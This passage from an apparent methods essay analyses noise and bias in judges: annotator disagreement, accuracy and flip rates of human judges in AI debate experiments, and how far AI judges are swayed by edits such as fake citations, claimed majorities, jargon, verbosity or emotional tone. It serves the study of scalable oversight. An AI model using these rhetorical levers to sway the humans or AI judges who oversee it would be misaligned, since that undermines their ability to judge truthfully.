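Of this 44%, 40 points are the average of the judge's flip rates in the two positions (32% and 48%), and the other 4 points are the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.6. A tester who had only the swapped repeats would count the whole 44% as noise, although part of it comes from a consistent preference for the left. A judge who always picks the left answer would flip on every swapped repeat and on none of the plain ones. To separate noise from this preference, a tester needs some repeats in each order. This also applies to debates, where one side speaks first or appears on the left of the screen.

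Qiu and colleagues also included catch items, pairs in which the two answers were identical. The annotators gave the top score in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two, so they were paying attention. But identical answers are the easiest case for a similarity rating, and a judge who rates them perfectly may still be inconsistent on a close pair. In a preference task, identical pairs can also reveal a bias toward one position. If a judge who has to choose picks the left answer 30 times out of 40, the text can't be the reason, so the judge must have a habit of choosing the left.

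### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers who build datasets traditionally treat disagreement between annotators as error. They ask several people to label each text, keep the majority label as the correct one, and report agreement as a sign of quality. One good reason for this is that they need a definite label for each text to train a system and score it. Another is that much disagreement comes from fatigue, inattention or unclear instructions, and is not worth preserving.

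Over the past decade or so, a growing group of researchers has argued that this discards something valuable, because many questions have several legitimate answers. A majority vote on whether a joke is offensive can erase the view of the minority the joke targets. Some texts are also ambiguous whoever reads them. One Estonian annotator asked whether the statement that all humans have a right to clean drinking water is objective or subjective, and more careful reading would not settle that.

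A project can settle part of the dispute by deciding what its labels are for. In the hate-speech study, the instructions were deliberately minimal so that annotators would apply their own judgement, and disagreement between them was expected. The Setswana students had written rules that a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and an explicitly evaluative one is negative. Under those rules, a student who labels a plain report of a car crash as negative has made a mistake, even if the reaction is reasonable.

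Abdulmumin and colleagues accept both views and try to separate the two kinds of disagreement within their corpus. They regard confusion between negative and neutral as real ambiguity, because political commentary in Setswana is often indirect or ironic and annotators had trouble with this pair from the start. They attribute the decline in the later batches to tired annotators because, they say, confusion grew across all pairs of labels. But their own counts make the two kinds harder to separate, since confusion between negative and neutral also grew in the later batches, while confusion involving the mixed and indeterminate labels stayed negligible throughout. Tiredness apparently increased disagreement largely on texts that were already ambiguous, so the same disagreement could reflect both.

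Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using repeated labels to separate noise from settled differences in point of view. In the four-task experiment, only about a quarter of the disagreement between annotators came from differences that lasted two weeks, which limits how much of it could reflect settled views. But an annotator may label a text differently the second time because it supports two readings, and the inconsistency is then evidence about the text even though it is noise in the annotator.

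Shvets (2026) argues in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that one reader's changes of mind are worth recording. Shvets, the only human reader, divided three Sumerian myths into segments three times each, with five weeks to ten months between readings, and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The places where segments began were fairly stable between readings, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the functions were not, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29. The changes followed a pattern in two of the myths, where the readings went through much the same functions but often began them one step earlier or later. Shvets concludes that combining several annotators' labels into a single answer erases the interpretation that makes human labels valuable.

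The evidence for this is thin, as Shvets acknowledges. It comes from one person, who also invented the labels, and Shvets noticed the one-step shift before devising a test for it. The data also cannot show whether the reader reinterpreted the myths over the months or was unsure each time. As Shvets suggests, a second reading after a short interval would help answer that.

It is hard to tell which changes of mind are informative, even if they are informative in general. When the two trained readers in the four-task study sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their kappa was 0.47 on entailment, 0.26 on offensive language, 0.11 on sentiment and 0.02 on anaphora, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

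## Disagreement among human judges in AI debate experiments

In four experiments published between 2023 and 2026, human judges evaluated debates, but no judge saw an unchanged debate twice, so the experiments provide no flip rate for human debate judges. They do show how often judges were right, how often people changed their answers after reading a debate, and how often readers of the same story disagreed, and each of these results puts some limit on how noisy the verdicts could be.

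### Debates about stories the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Each debate concerned a reading comprehension question about a science fiction story. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time. They were right 74% of the time in consultancy, where the judge questions a single expert who argues for a randomly assigned answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy.

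The rules allowed each participant to judge only one question about each story, so no judge could give a second verdict on the same question. Judges also learned the right answer after every session, so a repeat verdict would have tested their memory.

A repeat would also be hard to define, because the judge helps shape the debate. After each round the judge comments on the arguments, gives a probability for each answer, and decides whether to continue. If the same people debated the same question again, their speeches would differ, and a change in the verdict could come from the speeches as much as from the judge. A tester can isolate the judge's noise by asking the judge for a second verdict on the finished transcript, but reading a transcript is a different task from taking part in a debate.

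The analysis of mistakes suggests that both sources matter. In 46% of the mistakes in debates between people, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A judge who reread such a transcript would probably make the same mistake, since the missing evidence would still be missing. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had ended the session too early, either after a single round or just after changing their mind. These are better candidates for occasion noise, because a more patient judge might have asked for another round. The scoring rule gave judges a reason to be patient. A judge who put probability p on the right answer after continuing t times scored

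log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who stopped at 70% scored −0.51 if the answer was right, while one more round that raised the probability to 90% would have improved the score to −0.20. But some judges may always stop early, which would be a lasting habit, not occasion noise.

Timing complicates the comparison between debate and consultancy. The researchers collected debates from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, by which time many judges had months of practice and feedback. If practice made them better, the ten-point gap understates the advantage of debate. If they had grown bored, the gap overstates it. Averaging over many sessions tends to cancel out random differences between verdicts, but not the effect of a gradual change in the judges.

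*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and questions from the same dataset. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. A story could appear only once in the human experiments, so this design had no repeats either.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, tested them, and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They didn't select on accuracy because they wanted a method that would work when nobody knows the right answers. The filter may have removed consistent judges with unusual views as well as careless ones, and it probably made the panel more uniform than the group it came from. The 88% therefore describes selected and trained judges, and judges recruited without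 such a filter would probably disagree more.

### How much noise an accuracy figure allows

If a judge's repeat verdicts are independent of the first ones and just as accurate, the judge's accuracy sets an upper limit on the flip rate but doesn't determine it. A judge with an 88% chance of being right on every question would flip on 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of repeats, which is the maximum for that accuracy. A judge who is always right on 76% of questions and tosses a coin on the other 24% would also be 88% accurate, but would flip on only 12% of repeats. A judge who is always right on 88% of questions and always wrong on the rest would never flip.

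A flip rate of 21% is the highest possible at 88% accuracy. Because the curve 2p(1 − p) is concave, any mixture of easier and harder questions with the same average accuracy gives a lower rate. Two judges picked at random from the same pool also disagree at most 21% of the time.

| Experiment | Condition | Accuracy | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate between people | 84% | 27% |
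| Michael and colleagues | Consultancy with a person | 74% | 38% |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate between AI systems | 88% | 21% |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy with an AI system | 78% | 34% |
| Khan and colleagues | Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |

The ceilings on noise are too high to be of much use. If a tester reworded the arguments in debates like Khan and colleagues' and 15% of the verdicts changed, the wording could have had a strong effect or none. On harder debates, where accuracy is close to 50%, the ceiling is also close to 50%, so accuracy gives almost no information about noise.

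### Answers before and after a debate

The stories were fiction, so judges began with no opinion about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who did have opinions. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the study used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and grouped judges by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. Prior beliefs are a natural source of stable pattern noise. A climate sceptic may lean towards the same side in every debate about warming, whenever they judge it, while judging other subjects much as everyone else does.

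Carro and colleagues followed a similar approach with 507 participants, but used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement about the general subject. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Each participant had only one session, partly so that one debate couldn't influence judgments of the next.

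Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 right answers) to 57.6% (53). Nineteen people went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so a quarter of the answers changed. In the consultancy group, a larger share changed their answers (34 of 80), but accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, because 18 people went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right.

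The consultancy changes nearly cancel out, which could result from noise or from persuasion. A persuasive consultant assigned at random to the true or the false answer would move judges in both directions about equally. This balance shows only that the consultancy didn't favour the truth.

The reported p-value for the rise in the debate group, 0.028, comes from McNemar's test. The test uses only the people who changed their answers and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 if both directions were equally likely. An exact calculation gives about 0.003, which Carro and colleagues' correction for running many tests raises to 0.028. The split is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

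The debate's effect on these people is less certain. They began below 50%, so a debate that merely made them doubt their first answers could have raised accuracy towards 50% without helping them see which statement was true. Afterwards, 53 of the 92 were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Two other groups in the study also read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. Across all three groups, 157 of the 324 readers were right before the debate and 190 after it. Random guessing would very rarely produce 190, so the debates did help people find the truth, raising accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average.

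Prior beliefs affected accuracy both before and after the debate. In the group of 92, people who held the true general belief went from 62% to 70% accuracy on the specific question, and those who held the false one went from 20% to 44%, so the gap between them narrowed from 42 points to 26. If all the debates were equally hard, two people with the same general belief would disagree about 46% of the time after a debate, and two people with different beliefs about 52%. The difference in belief adds 6 or 7 points, the square of the 26-point gap (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Most of the disagreement would therefore have occurred without that difference, even though belief strongly affected accuracy. The study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was occasion noise.

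Two of the groups discussed the debate and then answered the question a third time, which is the closest the experiment came to a repeated judgment. In the group where people talked only to one another, 13 of 127 changed their answers, seven from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. In the group where each person talked to two AI models, 15 of 105 changed, six from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right. These flip rates of 10% and 14% over a few minutes are lower than those of annotators who waited weeks. But the discussion may have changed some minds, and people who remembered their previous answer may have wanted to stick to it, so neither figure measures occasion noise alone.

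### Panels of three

Carro and colleagues also tested whether voting helps. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in any of the three conditions. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, a gain of 19.4 points (p = 0.028). When votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence, the gain was the same size, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

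A majority vote repairs errors that judges make independently. If each of three judges is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3a² − 2a³

When individual accuracy, a, is close to 0.5, the accuracy of the majority vote changes by 1.5 percentage points for every point of change in a. Voting can therefore increase the benefit of a debate as well as correct individual lapses. Of the 216 people in the groups, 43 went from wrong to right after the debate and 15 went from right to wrong, which raised individual accuracy by 13.0 points. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 19.4 points, the same as the groups' gain.

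The match is suspiciously close, and it is weak evidence that the judges' errors were independent. If the three members of each group had always agreed, the groups would have gained 13.0 points, the same as the individuals. The difference between 13.0 and 19.4 is fewer than five of the 72 groups. The standard error of the groups' gain is at least 4.7 points, so the data can't distinguish full independence from a good deal of shared error.

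The 19.4 points also compare a vote before the debate with a vote after it, but a designer deciding whether to pay for three judges needs to know how much better a panel is than a single judge. The 324 readers were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. If their errors were independent, the formula predicts that panels of three such readers would be right 62.8% of the time, which is about what the groups achieved. That is four points better than a single reader, with a standard error of nearly six points. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did.

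The groups consist of people whose individual answers had already shown that debate works, so the vote doesn't independently confirm it. The researchers also formed only one of many possible sets of groups. Averaging over every possible group of three from the same debate would have removed the chance variation from that choice, but not the limits of having about three readers per question.

More confident verdicts were more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. This fits the finding that doctors' less confident verdicts were more likely to change on a second reading. The next experiment found no such link between confidence and accuracy.

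### Detective stories with planted rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer than the others to testing how judges react to the way an argument is presented. The Brown University team used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each story, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom readers had often thought guilty. The judges read only the six-turn debate, in which both sides gave their accounts of the facts, then their arguments, then their rebuttals.

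The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using one of four interventions:

- **Anchoring** organised the later speeches around the facts that the side had presented at the start.
- **Fallacy** built the case on a logical error, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- **Jargon** replaced ordinary language with legal or forensic terms.
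- **Verbosity** made the speeches longer and more detailed.

The experiment applied four interventions to each side of four stories, in two versions each, which gave 64 manipulated debates. Each story also had one unmanipulated debate, for a total of 68. Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and analysed data from 369, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. Nobody saw a debate twice, with or without changes. Everyone also read the same short practice debate, but the researchers didn't record those verdicts as results. The 400 practice verdicts could have served as a noise audit, though probably an easy one.

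The researchers excluded 31 people, 29 of whom had read faster than 400 words a minute. Their preregistered plan was to exclude people who failed attention checks, and it didn't mention reading speed. Fast readers plausibly add noise, so the rule is sensible, but it would have been better to set it in advance.

### Verdicts on the unmanipulated debates

Seventy-two people judged the debates whose wording had not been manipulated, about 18 for each of the four stories. Of these judges, 51 (70.8%) chose side A, which always spoke first. Side A accused the real culprit in only two of the stories, so this preference didn't make the judges accurate. They were right 37 times out of 72 (51%).

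If every judge had the same 70.8% chance of choosing side A in every story, two judges of the same debate would have disagreed 41% of the time. This is again an upper limit, because that chance may have differed between stories. A second estimate comes from the 242 people who explained their verdicts in writing, most of whom had read manipulated debates. They were right 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% of the time on the four stories, so two of them picked at random from the same story would have named different suspects between 40% and 50% of the time. If the planted rhetoric had about the same effect everywhere, it can have added only one or two percentage points to that rate. By comparison, the InstructGPT labellers, who chose between chatbot answers, disagreed about a quarter of the time.

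The explanations give some idea of why people disagreed. In a story about a stolen necklace, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. It's impossible to know whether a reader who overlooked the marks would overlook them again a month later (stable pattern noise) or notice them on a better day (occasion noise). Another participant, choosing between two porters, wrote that the evidence was too thin and that they sided with the more reserved one, being reserved themselves. That participant would probably react the same way again. Seventeen of the 242 cited a hunch or gave no reason, and their verdicts might easily have gone the other way.

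In the story about a missing briefcase, which had 29% accuracy, most readers made the same mistake. A majority vote would have lowered accuracy further, as with any error that judges share.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people favoured whichever side spoke first. In the unmanipulated debates, judges were right 75% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. But the speaking order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and the necklace, and second in the other two. The judges may have done better on the first pair because of the order or because those stories were easier. If order made no difference, the culprit's accuser would still speak first in both of the easiest stories one time in six by chance. Showing each debate in both orders would have separated the two explanations,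 which is also why a preference test needs some pairs with the answers swapped.

### How the average shift survives the noise

Liu and colleagues needed a measure that wouldn't mix up persuasion with truth. The rhetoric helped the culprit's accuser in half of the manipulated debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half, so a change in overall accuracy would tend to cancel out. Judges were in fact right 51% of the time with and without manipulation. The researchers therefore modelled the probability that a judge chooses side A:

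logit P(A) = α + βX

Here logit P is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). X is +1 if the rhetoric is on side A, −1 if it is on side B, and 0 if there is none. The number α describes how judges lean without rhetoric, and a positive β means that they move towards whichever side uses it. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which give these probabilities:

| Rhetoric | Judges | Chose side A | Model's estimate |
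|---|---|---|---|
| On side A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| None | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| On side B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The reported shift is half the distance between the first and last estimates, or 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A simpler calculation gives the same number. Judges chose the side with the rhetoric in 174 of the 297 manipulated debates, or 58.6%, which is 8.6 points above an even split.

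Noise in individual verdicts can't easily create a shift like this. The researchers assigned people to debates by a fixed schedule in order of arrival, which works like random assignment as long as the kind of person arriving is unrelated to the schedule. Tired, careless and biased judges then end up in both groups in similar proportions. Their noise makes each group's percentage less precise, and the interval from 2.9 to 14.2 already allows for that. Because the two groups contain different people, nobody has to give a second verdict, so memory of an earlier one can't affect the comparison.

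Noise can hide part of an effect. If the judges' attention lapsed on 20% of verdicts, as in the earlier example, a true shift of 14.3 points among attentive judges would appear as 8.6. The shift is the effect of the rhetoric on these particular people, reading at this pace for this bonus.

Comparing percentages also takes far fewer verdicts to detect a difference between the two versions than counting changed verdicts does. If the same judges had read both versions, with no memory of the first reading, and had chosen each side with a probability equal to the observed percentage, they would have changed sides 50% of the time, compared with 47% if they had read the same version twice.

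The unmanipulated debates fit the model poorly. Judges chose side A slightly less often when it had the rhetoric than when neither side did, but they chose side B 50.3% of the time when it had the rhetoric, compared with 29.2% when neither side did. The rhetoric appeared to help only the side that spoke second, but just 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, too few to tell whether the effect was the same on both sides. A calculation from the published counts suggests that a misfit this large would arise about 5% of the time if the model were right. The uncertainty about the two sides barely affects the 8.6-point figure, which comes almost entirely from comparing the two manipulated groups.

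### Which debates moved people

Noise is a much bigger problem for finer questions. The estimates for the four interventions were 9.2 points for anchoring, 7.1 for fallacy, 7.2 for jargon and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, and a test found no evidence that they differed (p = 0.956). These results don't show that any intervention failed, because each estimate rests on only 72 to 76 manipulated verdicts and has a standard error of 5.5 to 5.8 points. A test of this size would detect a true effect of 8.6 points only about a third of the time, even before correcting for having run four tests. Ranking the interventions by estimated effect would be no more reliable.

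Each debate had far too few judges to reliably measure the effect of manipulation on that debate alone. About five people judged each manipulated debate, so the standard error of their percentage is about 22 points when opinions are evenly divided. The difference between that percentage and the one for the unmanipulated version, which had about 18 judges, has a standard error of about 25 points. An 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift in one debate would require roughly 530 judges for each version.

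Some debates would look especially persuasive even if the rhetoric worked equally well in all of them. Suppose each judge had a 58.6% chance of following the rhetoric. With five judges per debate, all five would follow it in about four of the 64 debates, and at most one would follow it in about six others. The rhetoric would seem to have worked very well in the first group and very badly in the second, although the groups would differ only by chance. A tester who reused the four "best" debates in a new experiment would probably see their effect shrink towards the average, just as the Estonian annotators' most extreme scores did in the second round.

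The judges' own reports don't help much either. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased argument, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 88 people who correctly identified the side with the rhetoric chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the rhetoric may lead people to discount it. But the question came after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. Confidence did not indicate accuracy, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy rose among confident judges. The debates may explain the difference, because a story that misleads most of its readers will leave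 many of them confidently wrong.

### What the shift leaves out

The 64 manipulated debates aren't a fair sample of what the four interventions do. Before any person read them, six AI judges gave a verdict on each debate and on its unmanipulated version. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if at least one AI judge had moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none had moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. According to their published table, exactly one of the six AI judges had changed its verdict in 38 of the 64 debates.

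Some of those single changes may have been noise in the AI judge, which would make the filter weaker than it seems. The filter doesn't undermine the result for human judges, because their verdicts played no part in the selection. But the 8.6 points apply to rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. The filter would have removed rhetoric that no AI judge responds to, which might have less effect on people or might work on them through weaknesses that AI judges don't share.

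The interval has a similar limit. The researchers calculated it by resampling the 369 participants, so it shows how much the shift might vary with other people reading the same debates, but not with other stories. The judges' accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories, and rhetoric could well be more effective in some stories than in others. More participants would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other stories.

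The experiment is also a weaker test of whether debate itself protects judges than its design suggests. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original points and couldn't object that a claim had become a straw man or that the new technical terms meant nothing. The shift of 8.6 points may therefore be larger than the same rhetoric would achieve in a live debate, where an opponent who wanted to win would have every reason to object. On the other hand, AI systems trained to win would try many more phrasings than the two versions of each intervention that the judges saw.

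Finally, most of the interventions change more than the wording. The verbosity version adds a supporting reason for the side, so judges who favoured it may have been responding to a stronger case. The anchoring version changes where earlier information appears in the speech. The fallacy version keeps the facts but draws a different inference from them, and a judge may reasonably react to that, though ideally by trusting the argument less. Only the jargon version comes close to being just a rewording.

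The estimate for jargon was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8, so the results are compatible with both no effect and an effect twice as large as the average. If the true effect is 7.2 points, an experiment would need about 380 people judging debates with jargon, five times as many as took part, to have a good chance of distinguishing it from zero.

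## AI judges sent the same prompt twice

Unlike the people in the debate experiments, AI judges remember nothing from one request to the next, and a repeat usually costs less than a cent. Testers can therefore easily measure the excess, the flips under an edit beyond those under a plain repeat. The clearest published example is by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*

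They tested 15 AI judges on CALM, a benchmark that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* to find which irrelevant features sway AI judges. The judge reads a question and two answers, one of which the dataset marks as better, and picks one. The tester then makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, and asks again.

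Seven of the judges are language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026, that write a short explanation and end with a verdict. The other eight are typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Each judge received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 edited prompts once. The answers being judged are shorter than a debate and don't respond to each other, so the method is more relevant to debate than the numbers are.

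### Robustness, consistency and excess

The method compares three verdicts: the first verdict on the original prompt, the verdict on a repeat of that prompt, and the verdict on an edited version. Two rates summarise them:

- The **robustness rate**, RR, is the share of edited prompts on which the verdict matches the first one.
- The **consistency rate**, CR, is the share of repeats on which the verdict matches the first one.

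In terms of these rates, the excess is

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Ye and colleagues defined and reported how often AI judges changed their verdicts when they altered a prompt and when they sent the same prompt twice, but did not subtract the second rate from the first. They wrote that a changed verdict "indicates the presence of bias", but their own results show that it can also be noise. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts when they replaced the neutral labels on the answers with the names of AI models, and 14.4% when they resent unchanged prompts from the same dataset, so the names had no detectable effect on how often its verdicts changed.

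The excess can be smaller than the true effect of an edit. Suppose the edit alone would reverse a share b of verdicts, and chance alone would reverse a share r, which is 1 − CR. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that both of them reverse ends up where it started. An edited prompt therefore produces a changed verdict only if exactly one of them acts. If they act independently, this happens with probability b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r. Subtracting r, the rate on a plain repeat, gives

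E = b(1 − 2r) = b(2CR − 1)

A judge with a CR of 80% and an RR of 71% changes 20 of 100 verdicts on a repeat and 29 after the edit, an excess of 9 points. But b, the share of verdicts that the edit reversed, is 0.09 / 0.6 = 15%. Chance turns 3 of those 15 verdicts back, leaving 12 changed, and reverses 17 of the other 85, for a total of 29.

Independence is doubtful, because chance and the edit probably both act on close calls. If s is the share of prompts on which both act, the excess is b − 2s, so more overlap makes the excess smaller. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the excess never overstates the effect, provided that chance reverses verdicts as often on edited prompts as on repeats. They chose not to divide by 2CR − 1 to recover b, because that relies on independence and magnifies random error for the least consistent judges. Dividing would have made little difference for most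 of their judges, but at a CR of 91%, the lowest in the study, the excess is about 18% below b under independence.

### When an excess is large enough to count

An excess can also arise by luck, so the researchers ran a permutation test. If an edit has no effect, an edited prompt is just another repeat, and it shouldn't matter which verdicts on an item came from the repeat and which from the edits. The test of claimed majorities, for instance, has four edited versions of each item (60%, 70%, 80% and 90%), which with the repeat makes five verdicts to compare with the first. A computer picks one of the five at random to serve as the repeat, does the same for every item, and recalculates the excess. The p-value is the share of 10,000 such shuffles in which the excess was at least as large, in either direction, as the real one.

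Suppose the judge with a CR of 80% and an RR of 71% was tested on 100 items with one edit each, and changed ten verdicts on both the repeat and the edit, ten only on the repeat and 19 only on the edit. Shuffling affects only the 29 items where only one of the two verdicts changed, and each is equally likely to fall on either side. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 10 happens about 14% of the time, so the 9-point excess could easily be luck. With 400 items and the same proportions, a split that uneven would happen about once in a thousand shuffles.

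A very consistent judge poses the opposite problem, because even a handful of changed verdicts is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues paired decision models with tests in which the verdict should have stayed the same, and found a significant excess in 81 of the 88 combinations. They therefore also set a smallest effect of interest of 5 points, below which an effect is too small to matter. They counted a judge as biased in a test only if the whole 95% interval for its excess was above 5 points, and 43 of the 88 combinations met this rule.

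The rule also distinguishes small effects from uncertain ones. The decision model Jev had an excess of 2 points when the answers included model names, with an interval of 0 to 4, so any effect is below the margin. Another decision model, Solar Decide, had an excess of 8 points when the worse answer included a fake citation, but the interval was 3 to 14, so the result is unclear.

The 5-point margin is a judgement call, and the researchers also reported results for 2 and 10 points. Some conclusions depended on the margin. Model names swayed seven of the eight decision models at 2 points, three at 5 points and two at 10, but an emotional tone swayed all eight at every margin.

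The probabilities from decision models need a baseline too, because an edit can move a probability without reversing the verdict. The researchers measured a noise floor, the average absolute change in the probability when they sent the same prompt again. It was 0.003 for the median decision model and about 0.10 for Solar.

The noise floor is a fair threshold for the movement on one prompt but too strict for an average. Claimed majorities raised Solar's probability for the favoured answer by 0.06 on average, which is below Solar's noise floor. The effect may still be real, because random movements in opposite directions would mostly cancel out over 1,756 prompts.

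### What the repeats revealed

The judges were much more consistent than people usually are. On 533 mathematics and science questions, where both answers were correct but one was less clear, every judge repeated at least 97% of its verdicts. On 439 more open-ended questions, six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, while the 2026 language models repeated between 90.7% and 98.2%.

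Temperature controls how much randomness a language model uses when it picks words, but setting it to zero didn't guarantee identical verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B ran at zero and repeated 91.1% of its verdicts on the open-ended questions. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its provider's default and repeated 98.2%.

A baseline flip rate measured on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran AI judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in 61.3% of cases. In each of the other cases, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so its flip rate (the share of pairs that disagree) was at least about 26%.

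The robustness rate alone would have misled the researchers about which judges are easily swayed. Two judges with almost the same rate can react very differently to an edit:

| Judge and edit | CR | RR | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 4B (decision model), model names | 100% | 85% | 15 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (language model), model names | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| Kev 4B, note about identity | 100% | 91% | 9 points |
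| Claude Haiku 5.5, note about identity | 91% | 89% | 2 points |

Kev and Haiku reacted equally to model names by the robustness rate, and Kev reacted slightly less to a note that one assistant was, for example, female or a refugee. But most of Haiku's verdict changes would have happened even if the prompt had stayed the same. In 11 tests, the verdict should not have changed. The median decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of them by the robustness rate, but in only three by the excess, which leaves out changes that would have happened anyway.

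The next table shows how many judges exceeded the 5-point margin in each of these tests.

| Edit | Decision models (of 8) | 2026 language models (of 5) | 2024 language models (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Answers in swapped order | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 5 | 0 | 1 |
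| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak model's on the better | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Padding in the better answer | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Note about identity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Note about favourite food | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the edits to tone and padding reword an answer. Tone had the strongest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the median decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The excess rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the judges were wrong to react. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, which may also have been less clear, and clarity was already one of the few differences between the two answers. Lukassen and colleagues note that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, and that only having people judge the same answers could show whether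 the rewrites changed more than the tone.

The neutral note in the last row, which said that one assistant identified as a software engineer, is a second baseline. It had the same format as the identity notes. The median decision model had an excess of 3 points for the identity notes and 4 for the neutral one, so the identities themselves seem to have had little effect. A plain repeat couldn't have shown this, since the repeated prompt contained no note. Kev was an exception, with 9 points for the identity notes and 5 for the neutral one. The researchers also warn that a one-sentence label is a poor test of whether a judge treats groups fairly.

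### Mostly close calls

The edits mainly reversed verdicts that the decision models were unsure of. When a model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, 30% of verdicts flipped, compared with only 3% when it had given more than 0.9. These figures leave out the two tests with the largest effects, which gave the better answer an emotional tone or a fake citation. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between tests and judges, each extra 0.1 of confidence halved the odds of a flip. The two strongest edits also reversed confident verdicts, with the emotional tone flipping about half of those given a probability above 0.9 and the fake citation flipping 14%.

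A decision model's stated probability is different from p, the probability that a judge picks side A on a given reading. Clef, another decision model, gave the same verdict every time a prompt was repeated, so its p was close to 0 or 1 on every prompt, even when it gave its choice a probability of only 0.55. Repeating a prompt can't identify such a judge's close calls, but a small edit can change its verdict on them. Comparing only verdicts also misses some of an edit's effect. When prompts were edited to claim a majority, add citations to the worse answer, swap the order or add emotional tone, the median decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on between 19% and 24% of prompts.

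When a language model writes out its verdict, its close calls do show up as changed verdicts if the same prompt is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) sent 80 pairs of answers to two AI judges ten times each, in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the pairs and had a flip rate of about 38% on the rest. Its overall flip rate of 2.9% therefore came from a few pairs on which its verdict was nearly a coin toss. The fingerprint examiners' changes were similarly clustered on particular prints.

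### Rewording the judge's instructions

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the study closest to this one in method. It kept the material the same and reworded the instructions, for example by asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct". On four tasks, 25 AI judges each answered both wordings twice. The researchers then subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings.

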